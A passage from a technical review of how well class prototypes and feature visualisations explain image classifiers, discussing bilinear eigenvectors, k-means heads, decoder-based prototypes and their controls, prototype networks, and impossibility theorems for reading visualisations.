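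On MNIST, the top positive eigenvector for each digit resembled either the whole digit or a characteristic part of it. For "5", the first two responded to the horizontal top stroke in different positions and the next two to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors showed evidence against a class, such as a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and discarding all but a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

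These clean images depended on regularisation. Without it, the eigenvectors were concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where the network had overfitted. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images worked best, and more noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors but did little to clean them up. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no visible difference, and shifting, rotating or blurring the training digits did not remove the overfitting. So although the bilinear form allows the weights to be displayed, whether they look like digits depends on the training. The edge pixels were still useful to see because they revealed a real fault, which Pearce and colleagues used to hand-build a border pattern that made the unregularised network misclassify digits.

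A network can be fooled even when its eigenvectors are readable. From an eigenvector that looked like a 3, Pearce and colleagues computed a mask designed to activate that eigenvector but not the other top ones. The mask did not look like a 3, but adding it to other digits made the network misclassify many of them as 3, even when the network had been trained with noise. A single eigenvector can also be a poor summary of a decision. For one badly written 5, the positive evidence was about equal for "5", "6" and "8", and the network chose correctly because the negative eigenvectors counted least against "5".

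Eigenvectors express a bilinear network's computation exactly, but for an ordinary ReLU classifier they explain only a bilinear substitute. Pearce and colleagues encountered this limit with a puzzle in which researchers had to work out the secret rule behind an MNIST classifier's labels. The labels depended on how similar an image was to one particular image of a 1, or to its negative. The top eigenvector of a bilinear network trained on the same task revealed the target image, but the method did not work on the original network.

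Pearce and colleagues reply that bilinear layers can replace ordinary ones with little loss in performance, and that it may be possible to convert existing networks. Many language models use gated layers, which already multiply two weighted sums but pass one of them through a nonlinear function first. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed that function from a language model with 1.1 billion parameters while continuing to train it. The model's loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long without the change. The converted model still differs from the original, and the experiment included no image classifier. The derivation also covers only one bilinear layer. In deeper networks, the method needs meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues had to learn from data with sparse autoencoders.

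### A k-means head

A smaller change is to replace only the last layer, as Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) do in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*. They start from the observation that an ordinary convolutional classifier already contains something like prototypes. Its earlier layers, the encoder, turn an image into a list of numbers z, the embedding. The final layer computes the score of class c as z·w_c, which increases as z lines up better with the weight vector w_c, so one can read w_c as a prototype of the class in embedding space.

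These prototypes represent the data poorly. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and the embeddings of its images was only 0.48. Boubekki and Clemmensen explain that the weights mark the side of a boundary on which a class lies, and the images need not cluster around them. They replace the final layer as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the embeddings of all training images.
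2. For each class, use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, and store the average of each group as a prototype.
3. Give a new image the class of the prototype nearest to its embedding.

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method and displays each prototype as the training image with the nearest embedding. This requires no decoder, whereas some prototype networks need one. The table gives results for a ResNet34 on digits, on photographs in ten classes (STL-10) and on 200 bird species (CUB-200). The similarities are for one k-means prototype per class, and the accuracies are for five per class.

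| Dataset | Similarity, weight vectors | Similarity, k-means | Accuracy, linear layer | Accuracy, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.48 | 0.88 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| STL-10 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| CUB-200 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 79.1% | 78.6% |

The gain in similarity is partly a result of how the prototypes are computed. With one prototype per class, k-means returns the average embedding, and hardly any other vector could have a higher average similarity to the class. The weight vectors are filters in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, so their low similarity does not mean that the linear layer works badly, and the accuracies are more informative. In the two-pixel example, choosing the nearer class mean gives about 67 per cent accuracy instead of 75, because it ignores the correlation between pixels. The ResNet34's accuracy hardly drops, presumably because its encoder has already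 separated the classes.

Gautam and colleagues say that the result is "another model" and not an explanation of the original. But the new classifier shares the original's whole encoder. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original's on seven datasets, and its heatmaps of important pixels were much closer to the original's than those of three prototype networks trained separately. Given the accuracies in the table, the two heads can disagree on at most 1.2 per cent of test images on MNIST, but on up to 42 per cent on CUB-200.

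Even where the heads agree, the encoder remains unexplained. A training image of a 7 is realistic and easy to read, but it does not show which features the network responds to. Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore also applied k-means to activations inside the encoder, so that each prototype represents part of an image. Using activations from the last three of the encoder's four blocks made the explanations more detailed but reduced accuracy to 98.5 per cent on MNIST and 52.8 per cent on CUB-200.

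## How much of a decoded prototype comes from the classifier

A search through a decoder for the prototype of "3" uses two trained models, and the finished picture does not show which of them supplied the shape, the slant or the thickness of the strokes. Montavon and colleagues describe how the balance depends on the expert, the density model p(x) in the objective log p(c|x) + log p(x). They illustrate four cases with a drawing:

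- With no expert, or a very coarse one, the search maximises p(c|x) alone, and the prototype may lie far from the data.
- With a slightly underfitted expert, such as one that only favours natural colours, the search avoids the strangest images but can still reveal faults in the classifier.
- With an expert that fits the data well, the search finds roughly the most likely input of the class.
- With an overfitted expert, log p(x) outweighs the classifier, and the search in effect maximises p(x).

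The two-pixel example shows how an overfitted expert can hide a classifier's faults. With a Gaussian expert centred halfway between the two classes and with the same covariance as each class, the prototypes are (0.85, 0.42) for class 1 and (0.15, 0.08) for class 0. If the expert is too narrow, with a covariance 100 times smaller, they become (0.505, 0.252) and (0.495, 0.248), which are practically the same image. With this narrow expert, any other linear classifier with weights of the same overall size would also give a prototype within 0.07 of the expert's centre. An overfitted model of real digits would have many narrow peaks near individual training images, so the search would tend to return an image close to one of them.

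### The average code

A decoder can dominate in the same way. In the 2017 digit comparison, the search ran over codes and maximised

log p(c|g(z)) − λ‖z − z̄‖²

where g is the decoder and z̄ is the average code of the images labelled c. The best code z* must do at least as well as z̄, where the penalty is zero. A log probability cannot exceed zero, so

λ‖z* − z̄‖² ≤ log p(c|g(z*)) − log p(c|g(z̄)) ≤ −log p(c|g(z̄))

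and therefore

‖z* − z̄‖ ≤ √(−log p(c|g(z̄)) / λ)

As λ grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the prototype approaches g(z̄), the decoding of the average code. This happens for any classifier that gives g(z̄) a nonzero probability of class c. The bound also holds for a search that stops early, provided it starts at z̄ and never lowers the objective.

λ need not be very large for this to happen. Suppose a classifier gives the decoded average of the 3s a probability of 0.99, which is likely if that average looks like a 3. With λ = 1, the best code is at most 0.1 away from z̄. If codes have 20 independent entries with variance 1, a typical code is about 4.5 from the centre. Two classifiers that both recognise the decoded average this well would therefore give almost the same prototype, however differently they treat other images.

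Centring the penalty on the class average makes the problem hard to notice. A large λ then gives ten different, recognisable digits, but the differences come from the labels used to compute the averages. If the penalty were the ordinary λ‖z‖², a large λ would give the same picture, g(0), for all ten digits, and the problem would be obvious. Montavon and colleagues do not report λ for the digit comparison or show the decoded averages next to the prototypes, so it is unclear how much the classifier contributed to the realistic digits.

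### Repeating the search with a different classifier

A simple control would settle much of this:

1. Compute the prototype as usual, and also decode the average code.
2. Randomise the classifier's weights and repeat the search with the same decoder, λ, starting code and number of steps.
3. Repeat the search again with a classifier trained on altered data, such as sevens that always have a crossbar.
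4. Compare the pictures.

If a decoded prototype hardly changes when a random classifier replaces the trained one, it contains almost no information about what the trained classifier learned. This comparison is not enough on its own, because the random classifier's gradients may be too small to move the code. A difference between the two pictures would then show only that the trained classifier had some effect. Training a classifier on altered data is more informative, since the experimenter knows which difference to look for.

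The closest tests use larger networks. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and changes it to raise a class logit, while penalising departures from the original. With a trained ImageNet network, the method altered a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards each of four chosen bird classes. With the top layers randomised, it altered the photograph towards seemingly random targets. As more layers were randomised, the penalty outweighed the class logit and the photograph stopped changing. The method passes the check, but the unchanged photograph was still perfectly realistic, so a realistic result doesn't show that the classifier shaped the image.

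*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) reports a similar effect with StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, as the decoder. The experimenters reversed the signs of one unit's largest weights, a few more each time, and after each change searched for the face that activated the unit most. Eventually the search could no longer move away from the prior's default code. Conversely, a random network can produce pictures that look informative. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) shows that matching activations in an untrained network is enough to reproduce the textures of images. The paper argues that if an untrained network gives the same visualisation as a trained one, the visualisation reveals only something about the architecture, not the training.

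In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of the third step. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes: the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and a copy of each with altered images. To alter the images, they cut them into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They computed prototypes for all three networks with the same generator. The prototypes of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, while those of the ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours.

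The generator was the same throughout, so the classifiers must have caused these differences. This is good evidence that a classifier can influence its decoded prototypes, at least when the penalty is as weak as the one used here (λ = 0.005). But the alterations were crude, and Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye. The experiment does not show that a small difference, such as a gap in a stroke, would also appear in the pictures. It also does not establish where the features shared by all the pictures come from.

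In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues examined classes, such as "school bus", whose prototypes did not show the whole object in a standard view. They moved the standard-view photographs from five such classes into new classes and trained a network on the result. The prototypes of the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers, while those of the original five still did not. In the original training set, only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs were standard views, compared with 31 per cent for "table lamp", whose prototypes usually looked complete. The odd views therefore seem to come from the classifier's training data, not from a failure of the search.

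Recognisable pictures are weak evidence that the classifier is accurate. A network trained on a tenth of the ImageNet photographs reached a validation accuracy of 20 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the ordinary network. Its prototypes were worse but still recognisable.

### A reference autoencoder

Another way to separate the two contributions is to measure what the decoder does without the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, propose this for a method called ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder. ClaDec reconstructs individual images from a classifier's activations instead of searching for class prototypes, but it raises the same question about the decoder. The procedure is:

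1. Freeze the classifier and choose one of its layers.
2. Train a decoder to rebuild each training image from the layer's activations, minimising the squared pixel error.
3. Train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture. Its encoder is free to learn whatever helps to rebuild the image.
4. For a given image, compare the original with both reconstructions.

If a detail is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder may simply be unable to produce it. If it is missing only from the reconstruction based on the classifier, the classifier's layer has probably discarded it. Schneider and Vlachos compared the two reconstructions on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For handbags, both lacked the detailed texture, but only the reference had the right grey tones. They conclude that the classifier does not rely on grey tones. The missing texture is not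 evidence about the classifier, because the decoder may be unable to produce it.

*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) extends the work to more networks. In one example, a ResNet misread a handwritten 9 as a 7. The pictures decoded from its earlier layers still looked like a 9 with a loop not quite closed. In later layers the opening widened, and the final layer gave a 7. The reference reconstructions remained accurate until the final layer, so most of the change came from the classifier. For another network on MNIST, the reconstruction error at the final layer was 13 times that of the reference.

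A decoder trained in this way shows what information the classifier retains, not how the classifier uses it. In the two-pixel example, the best linear decoder for the classifier's score adds (0.54, 0.27) to the image for every unit of score. This is a multiple of Σₓw, the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derived. The decoder therefore brightens pixel two as the score rises, even though the classifier gives that pixel a negative weight. Comparing the decoder with a reference still shows that the classifier's score largely cancels the lighting. An autoencoder with a one-number code would mostly encode the lighting and leave 5 per cent of the variation in the images unexplained, whereas decoding from the classifier's score leaves 57 per cent unexplained.

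The decoder also fills in missing detail with averages, because its squared error is lowest when it outputs the average of all images that share the same activations. When Schneider and Vlachos decoded from only 2 per cent of the units in a layer, some pictures were faint overlays of trainers and trousers, because those units did not distinguish the two. If a final layer encodes little beyond the class, its decoder will output something close to the class average. That picture may be a clean digit, but it does not show which features led the classifier to choose that class.

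Schneider and Vlachos also ran the control with an untrained classifier. The table shows how the results changed as they trained it for longer. The last column gives the results for a new classifier that they trained only on the decoded pictures and then tested on others like them.

| Training epochs | Accuracy of the classifier | Error when decoding from it | Error of the reference | Accuracy of a new classifier trained on the decoded pictures |
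|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 85.0% |
| 1 | 51% | 6.4 | 3.3 | 88.0% |
| 4 | 89% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 89.3% |
| 64 | 90% | 6.1 | 3.3 | 89.5% |

A clear decoded picture is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything, because the untrained network gave better reconstructions than the fully trained one. Schneider and Vlachos explain that random projections roughly preserve the distances between images, while training discards information that classification doesn't need. The pictures decoded from a network with chance-level accuracy contained enough detail for a new classifier to reach 85 per cent accuracy.

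They treat the last column as a test of fidelity, reasoning that faithful pictures should help another classifier do the same task. This test is weak because a decoder that always output the average image of the predicted class would pass it easily on MNIST, where the classifier is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The results are also mixed. For the final layer on Fashion-MNIST, pictures decoded from the classifier scored 6 percentage points above the reference in 2020 but about 1 point below it in 2022, with a deeper network.

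### Whether the picture has the right features

A more direct check is to feed the decoded picture back into the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos did this while training the decoder to minimise a weighted sum of the classifier's loss on the decoded pictures (weight α) and the reconstruction error (weight 1 − α). With α at 0, the pictures were recognisable, but the classifier's average loss on them was 4.4, compared with 2.3 for assigning equal probability to ten classes. A few confident mistakes can raise an average a lot, but this still suggests that the classifier often failed to recognise pictures decoded from its own activations. With α at 0.9, the loss fell to 0.75, while the reconstruction error rose only from 7.5 to 8.4. With α at 1, the loss was practically zero but the pictures were unrecognisable, so their earlier realism had come from the reconstruction term, not the decoder's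 architecture.

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, checked whether decoded images matched a whole list of features rather than only the class. They recorded the features from the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 for 200 photographs. For each photograph, they used a decoder to generate an image intended to have the same features, passed that image through the ResNet-50, and measured the squared distance between its features and the photograph's.

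One decoder, RCDM, was a diffusion model that other researchers had trained to turn such features into images. Its images were plausible, but their squared distance from the requested features averaged 277. The nearest other photograph in the dataset matched the features better, with an average of 71. Shirahama and colleagues' own decoder steers a ready-made diffusion model towards the requested features at every step. Its images averaged 8.6 and were closer than the nearest photograph in all but five cases.

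The reported distance is low partly because the method minimises that same distance and keeps the best image from each run. The finding about RCDM is more important here, since its training did not include any check of the features. A decoder can learn to produce convincing photographs of roughly the right kind without reproducing what the classifier computed.

However, many images can have nearly the same features, and the diffusion model influences which of them appears, so a match does not make a picture a complete account of the features. With CLIP's image encoder, one matching picture showed a wolf with broken anatomy, and another showed a grey fox that raters could not recognise. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be largely insensitive to anatomy. The search may also have exploited a weakness in the encoder, as happens with fooling images.

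The check can also reveal that a feature list corresponds to no realistic image. Shirahama and colleagues requested images with the features that CLIP computes for captions, which have the same format as its image features. The squared distance averaged 66, compared with less than 0.1 for features taken from photographs, and the pictures were unrelated to the captions. A prototype that is itself a point in a feature space may likewise correspond to no image.

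### Decoders trained with the classifier

If the decoder is part of the network from the start, training can make the classifier's features easier to decode. In *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021) trained a classifier and a decoder together and required that the image could be rebuilt from every layer's activations. Accuracy on MNIST was 97.8 per cent, compared with 97.1 for an ordinary network of the same kind. They point out that this training does not force a decoded image to keep its label, so in a second version they fed decoded images back into the classifier during training and penalised changes of label. That version's accuracy was 97.5 per cent.

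Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, went further and made prototypes part of the decision. Their prototype network for MNIST works as follows:

1. An encoder f with four convolutional layers turns the 784 pixels of an image into a code of 40 numbers.
2. A prototype layer stores 15 vectors p₁ to p₁₅ of the same length and computes the squared distance d_j = ‖f(x) − p_j‖² to each.
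3. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of all the distances, Σ_j w_kj d_j, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
4. A decoder g turns codes back into images, so g(p_j) is the picture of prototype j.

Everything is trained together on a loss with four terms:

E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E is the usual classification loss. R is the average squared error between an image x and its reconstruction g(f(x)), and minimizing it makes the decoder accurate on encoded images. R₁ is the average, over prototypes, of the squared distance to the nearest encoded training image, and it keeps each prototype in a region the decoder has learned to decode. R₂ is the average, over training images, of the squared distance to the nearest prototype, and it spreads the prototypes out so that every image has one nearby. On MNIST, the multipliers on R, R₁ and R₂ were all 0.05.

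Li and colleagues tested the last two terms, R₁ and R₂, on pictures of cars, using a network that had to identify the viewing angle. The decoded prototypes did not look like real images without R₁, and some were nearly identical to each other without R₂. On MNIST, the full network was 99.22 per cent accurate, compared with 99.23 per cent for a regular convolutional network. Most of its prototypes looked like sharp handwritten digits.

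The distances and weights are loyal to what the network computes, as Li and colleagues say of their explanations, but the decoder takes no part in classifying an image. A different decoder could produce unrelated pictures without changing any prediction. The pictures are credible because the decoder reconstructs training images with low error (R) and because R₁ keeps the prototypes close to the encodings of those images. A useful further check would be to encode each picture again and measure its distance from the original prototype, as Shirahama and colleagues do for features.

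The pictures may also be atypical. Schneider and Vlachos noticed that the "7" in Li and colleagues' figure has several small, uncommon marks and that a handbag prototype has an unusually short handle. R₁ only requires a prototype to be near one training image, which may itself be atypical.

### How the distances add up

The simplest prototype network has one prototype per class, and the logit for each class is the negative distance from the image to that class's prototype. The image gets the class of the nearest prototype, and the decoded picture shows directly what the prototype stands for. Li and colleagues instead let the network learn the weights that turn distances into logits, so every prototype affects every class.

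After training, most prototypes have one large negative weight, for the class they resemble. The one that looks like an 8, for example, has a weight of −20.45 for "8", so the logit for "8" drops quickly as an image gets farther from it. One exception looks like a 2, but its weights are −4.82 for "7", −4.14 for "8" and only −2.69 for "2". Li and colleagues interpret it as shared by the three classes, and point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail.

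They also list the distances for one test image of a 6, so the decision can be recomputed. The logit is 24.3 for "6" and 10.2 for "0", the runner-up. The image is closest to the three prototypes that look like 6s, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41. Yet these three lower the logit for "6" by 9.2 in total, because their weights for "6" are negative and distances are never negative. The other twelve prototypes raise it by 33.6.

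Being close to the 6s matters, because at a distance of 1.5 from each, the image would have lost 49 points instead of 9. But closeness only reduces a penalty, and the comparison with "0" depends mainly on the prototype that looks like a 0, which gives "6" an advantage of 19.2 points over "0". The three prototypes that look like 6s reduce that advantage by 7.8 points. So saying that the network chose "6" because the image resembles these 6s is an incomplete explanation, even in a network where the pictures and weights mostly agree.

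### Three experiments on handwritten digits

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look like a 0?*, by García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, examines cases where the pictures and the weights agree less well. The network has four stacked prototype layers. The first works like that of Li and colleagues. Each later layer encodes the list of distances from the layer before and compares the encoding with its own prototypes.

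A code in a deep layer summarises distances instead of pixels, so turning it into an image takes several steps. A decoder first converts the code into distances from the previous layer's prototypes. An algorithm then finds the point that lies at those distances, much as a GPS receiver finds its position from its distances to satellites. The network repeats these two steps down to the first layer, then decodes the result into an image.

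The first experiment used all ten digits, and the network was 98.05 per cent accurate. The first-layer prototypes were clear digits, the second-layer ones had only rough outlines, and the third- and fourth-layer ones were nearly indistinguishable from each other. García-Cuesta and colleagues attribute the blurring to the smaller codes in later layers, which force the network to merge patterns. That may be right, but a fourth-layer prototype also passes through three conversions before it reaches the image decoder, and each can add errors. The researchers report no reference, such as real digits sent through the same conversions, that would separate the two causes.

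In the second experiment, they copied the fourth-layer prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, froze them, and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about the same as before, and the pictures were now sharp. They then repeated this with frozen random vectors. To their surprise, accuracy was again comparable and the pictures were still sharp digits.

The loss function may explain this, because its R₁ term requires every prototype to have an encoded image nearby. If the prototypes cannot move, training can meet this requirement by moving the encoded images towards them, and the decoder then learns to turn that region into digits. A sharp picture is therefore no evidence that the prototype vector itself contained any information about digits. The picture can still be right, because a random vector can become a genuine prototype once the encoder has arranged the digits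 around it. García-Cuesta and colleagues similarly conclude that the meaning comes from the autoencoder and the arrangement of the code space.

The third experiment only required telling zeros from other digits. The four-layer network was 99.48 per cent accurate, although two of its last four prototypes looked like shapeless clouds. García-Cuesta and colleagues then transferred these four prototypes to a single-layer network, and accuracy rose to 99.83 per cent. In that network, the fourth prototype decoded to a clear "0", but its weights favoured the class "others" by 66 to 34 per cent. García-Cuesta and colleagues call such a prototype a possible decoy, meaning that it looks like one class but drives predictions for another.

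### What the 66 per cent measures

The 66 per cent is not the probability that the network assigns to an image resembling the prototype. García-Cuesta and colleagues took the prototype's two weights, reversed their signs and applied softmax. A result of 66 per cent means that the weight for "others" is lower than the weight for "0" by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Since the weights multiply distances, the fourth prototype changes the logit of "others" relative to "0" by

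−0.66 × d₄

where d₄ is the squared distance between the image's code and the prototype.

The contribution is zero for an image at the prototype, where d₄ is zero, and negative for every other image, which favours "0". The clear "0" therefore never adds evidence for "others". Its effect is the reverse of what a viewer would expect, because support for "0" grows with an image's distance from it. But García-Cuesta and colleagues overstate this effect when they call the clear "0" the decisive signal for "others". The twelve test images closest to the prototype were all well-formed zeros, and the network classified them all correctly.

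The other three prototypes must account for those correct answers. Write a_j for the weight of prototype j for "others" minus its weight for "0", so a₄ is −0.66. The network outputs "others" when Σ_j a_j d_j is positive. If all four prototypes favoured "others" in the paper's sense, every a_j would be negative and the network could never output "others", so at least one prototype must favour "0". When the network correctly classifies a zero very close to the fourth prototype, d₄ is tiny, so the remaining terms must add up to a negative number. At least one of the other three prototypes must then also favour "others", and the network classifies the zero correctly partly because it is far from that prototype.

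With two classes, the prototypes combine even more completely. Expanding the squares gives

Σ_j a_j ‖z − p_j‖² = A‖z − c‖² + constant, with A = Σ_j a_j and c = Σ_j a_j p_j / A

where z is the code of the image. Unless A is exactly zero, the network decides by the distance from the single point c, whatever the number of prototypes. This point is generally not one of the four that García-Cuesta and colleagues display. Decoding c would give a more relevant picture, although c may lie far from any encoded digit, where the decoder has had no training.

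The percentage also depends on the units of the code space. Doubling every code and prototype makes all squared distances four times as large. If we then divide the weights by four and adjust the decoder to match, every prediction and picture stays the same, but the 66 per cent becomes 54. Halving the codes and prototypes instead would make it 93. The score that García-Cuesta and colleagues use to measure how clearly prototypes belong to single classes also depends on these units, because it uses the same softmax. By their convention, the prototype of Li and colleagues that looks like a 2 would belong 60 per cent to "7", 30 per cent to "8" and 7 per cent to "2".

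García-Cuesta and colleagues' main warning still holds despite these objections, because the picture alone does not show what a prototype does in the decision. The July 2025 preprint called this a structural paradox inherent to the architecture, while the published version calls it "potentially intrinsic". The weaker wording is more accurate, because the problem comes from letting the network learn the weights freely. It disappears if each class has its own prototypes and an image gets the class of the nearest one. The researchers suggest training constraints that tie a prototype's appearance to its role, or checking for contradictions between the two after training.

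## Whether prototypes predict how a classifier treats real images

Someone who has studied a digit classifier's prototype of "7" might expect the classifier to reject a 7 with a faint top stroke. In practice, the accuracy of such predictions matters more than how realistic the prototype looks. Activation maximisation finds only the input that gives the highest output for a class, so these predictions rely on inferring the classifier's outputs for other images from the location of that maximum.

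### Two classifiers with the same prototype

Take an image of a plain vertical line and add a top stroke of darkness t, so that the image is a 1 when t is 0 and a 7 when t is 1. Suppose classifiers A and B compute the probability of "7" as

A(t) = 0.02t + 1.96 max(0, t − 0.5)

B(t) = 1.98t − 1.96 max(0, t − 0.5)

| Darkness of the top stroke | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
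| Probability of "7" from A | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Probability of "7" from B | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

Both probabilities are lowest without the stroke and highest with a full one, so A and B have the same prototype whether the search is for the maximum or the minimum. But when the stroke is half dark, A gives a probability near 0 that the image is a 7, while B gives one near 1. Both functions rise steadily with t, and a network with two ReLUs can compute either of them.

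### What the theorems rule out

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. The proof covers functions f that take an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and return a number between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. The reader of a visualisation gets the images with the lowest and highest outputs, along with both output values, which is more than most prototypes provide. The reader then uses some rule to predict f(x) for every other image x from this information. The paper calls this rule a "decoder", meaning whatever a person does to draw conclusions from a picture, not an image generator.

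Predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest outputs for every image is never wrong by more than half the range. For many classes of functions, no rule based on the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, whatever the visualisation shows. The proof uses pairs of functions like A and B, which have identical visualisations, so the rule must make the same prediction for both. On an image where one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, that prediction is off by at least half the range for one of them.

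The table gives the results for ten classes of functions.

| What the reader knows about f | Can the reader always predict f(x), even approximately? | Can the reader always tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average loss | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
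| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never decreases, or never increases, as pixels get brighter | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several pixels | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convex functions are slightly easier to predict, since the proof guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range. The result for linear functions of several pixels is more surprising. When pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, such a function is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0. The picture therefore shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. For example, 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99 are both highest at (1, 0) and lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) their values are 0.99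 and 0.01.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a penalty in the search can help with linear functions. For the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections, the prototype under the squared penalty, (1.45, −1.05), is a multiple of the weight vector. A reader who also knew that the classifier was linear, the value of λ, and the exact probability at the prototype could work out both weights and the constant b, and so predict the output for every image. This works even though the prototype looks nothing like class 1, but the reader has to know the classifier's form already.

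The theorems rule out a guarantee, but prototypes could still be useful. The theorems establish a large error on only one image, which may be static that nobody would give to the classifier. They also show only that a misleading function exists, and ordinary training may rarely produce it. For trained networks, the proof uses different training data for each function in the pair, so knowing that a classifier was trained on MNIST provides information that the theorem doesn't take into account.

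Geirhos and colleagues accept that these are worst-case results and leave open how often training produces such functions. They argue that it would be odd if training never did, because their counterexamples are very simple. In some experiments, people have predicted a unit's response better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems, but there is no known way to tell in advance whether reading the picture will work for a particular classifier.

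Tagade and Rumbelow correctly object that test sets have the same weakness, since two models can agree on every test image and still disagree on the next one. But a test set can give a statistical guarantee about future accuracy. If 10,000 test digits are a random sample of the digits a classifier will receive, and it classifies 99 per cent of them correctly, its future accuracy will be within about 0.2 percentage points of that figure, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A prototype is not a random sample, so it allows no similar calculation.

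The theorems assume that the search has found the true maximum, but in practice it often has not. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesised images for 90 inner units of a ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The synthesised images activated the unit more strongly than the photographs in about 31 per cent of comparisons for the Fourier method, 26 per cent for MACO and 56 per cent for VITAL.

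### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can drastically change its visualisations while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. This is possible because a network can process visualisations and real images through different units. To check whether ordinary networks do this too, Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test of path similarity. If a prototype of "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. For each layer, the test works as follows:

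1. Record the layer's activations for the prototypes and for real images.
2. Compute the Spearman correlation between the activations for pairs of inputs. This measures how similarly the two inputs rank the layer's units from least to most active.
3. Average the correlations for prototypes paired with real images of their class (s), for pairs of real images from the same class (s_same), and for pairs of real images from different classes (s_diff).
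4. Compute the normalised similarity, (s − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means that a prototype is as similar to real images of its class as those images are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than images of other classes are.

They applied the test to Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, using the method of Olah and colleagues to make ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that the activations for a visualisation of a cat resembled those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose in the last third, as expected, because those layers are closest to the class output that the search maximises. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

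A reviewer suggested that visualisations might fail only because they differ from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs, one with no classes in common with ImageNet. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class within these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the low scores, although visualisations may differ from the training data much more than either collection does.

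Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result is strong evidence against using pictures made with the tested method to infer how the middle layers treat photographs. But the test compares activations position by position, over as many as 802,816 values in one layer, so a picture with the right features in the wrong places gets a low score. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which lowers the standard for prototypes but doesn't remove the problem. Position should matter less for centred digits.

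A low score also does not show that a prototype is unfaithful, because a classifier may respond to a few disconnected strokes using different units than it uses for real 3s. The test is better suited to the narrower claim that a prototype shows how the classifier handles typical images.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation to meet this standard. Ideally, a prototype's activations should be closer to the average for the class than those of any single photograph. However, the search doesn't use photographs or a decoder. It minimises

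L = −S_c(x) + L_hf(x)

where S_c is the logit of the class and L_hf penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. Before this, a short preliminary search adjusts a random image until the network considers all classes about equally likely. The main search then changes the pixels directly for 512 steps, with random changes of size, rotation and position. These are weak priors like those in the section on reading prototypes without a decoder.

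They computed prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes and compared each prototype's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. The table gives the mean Spearman correlations over all layers.

| Compared with the class's average activations | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

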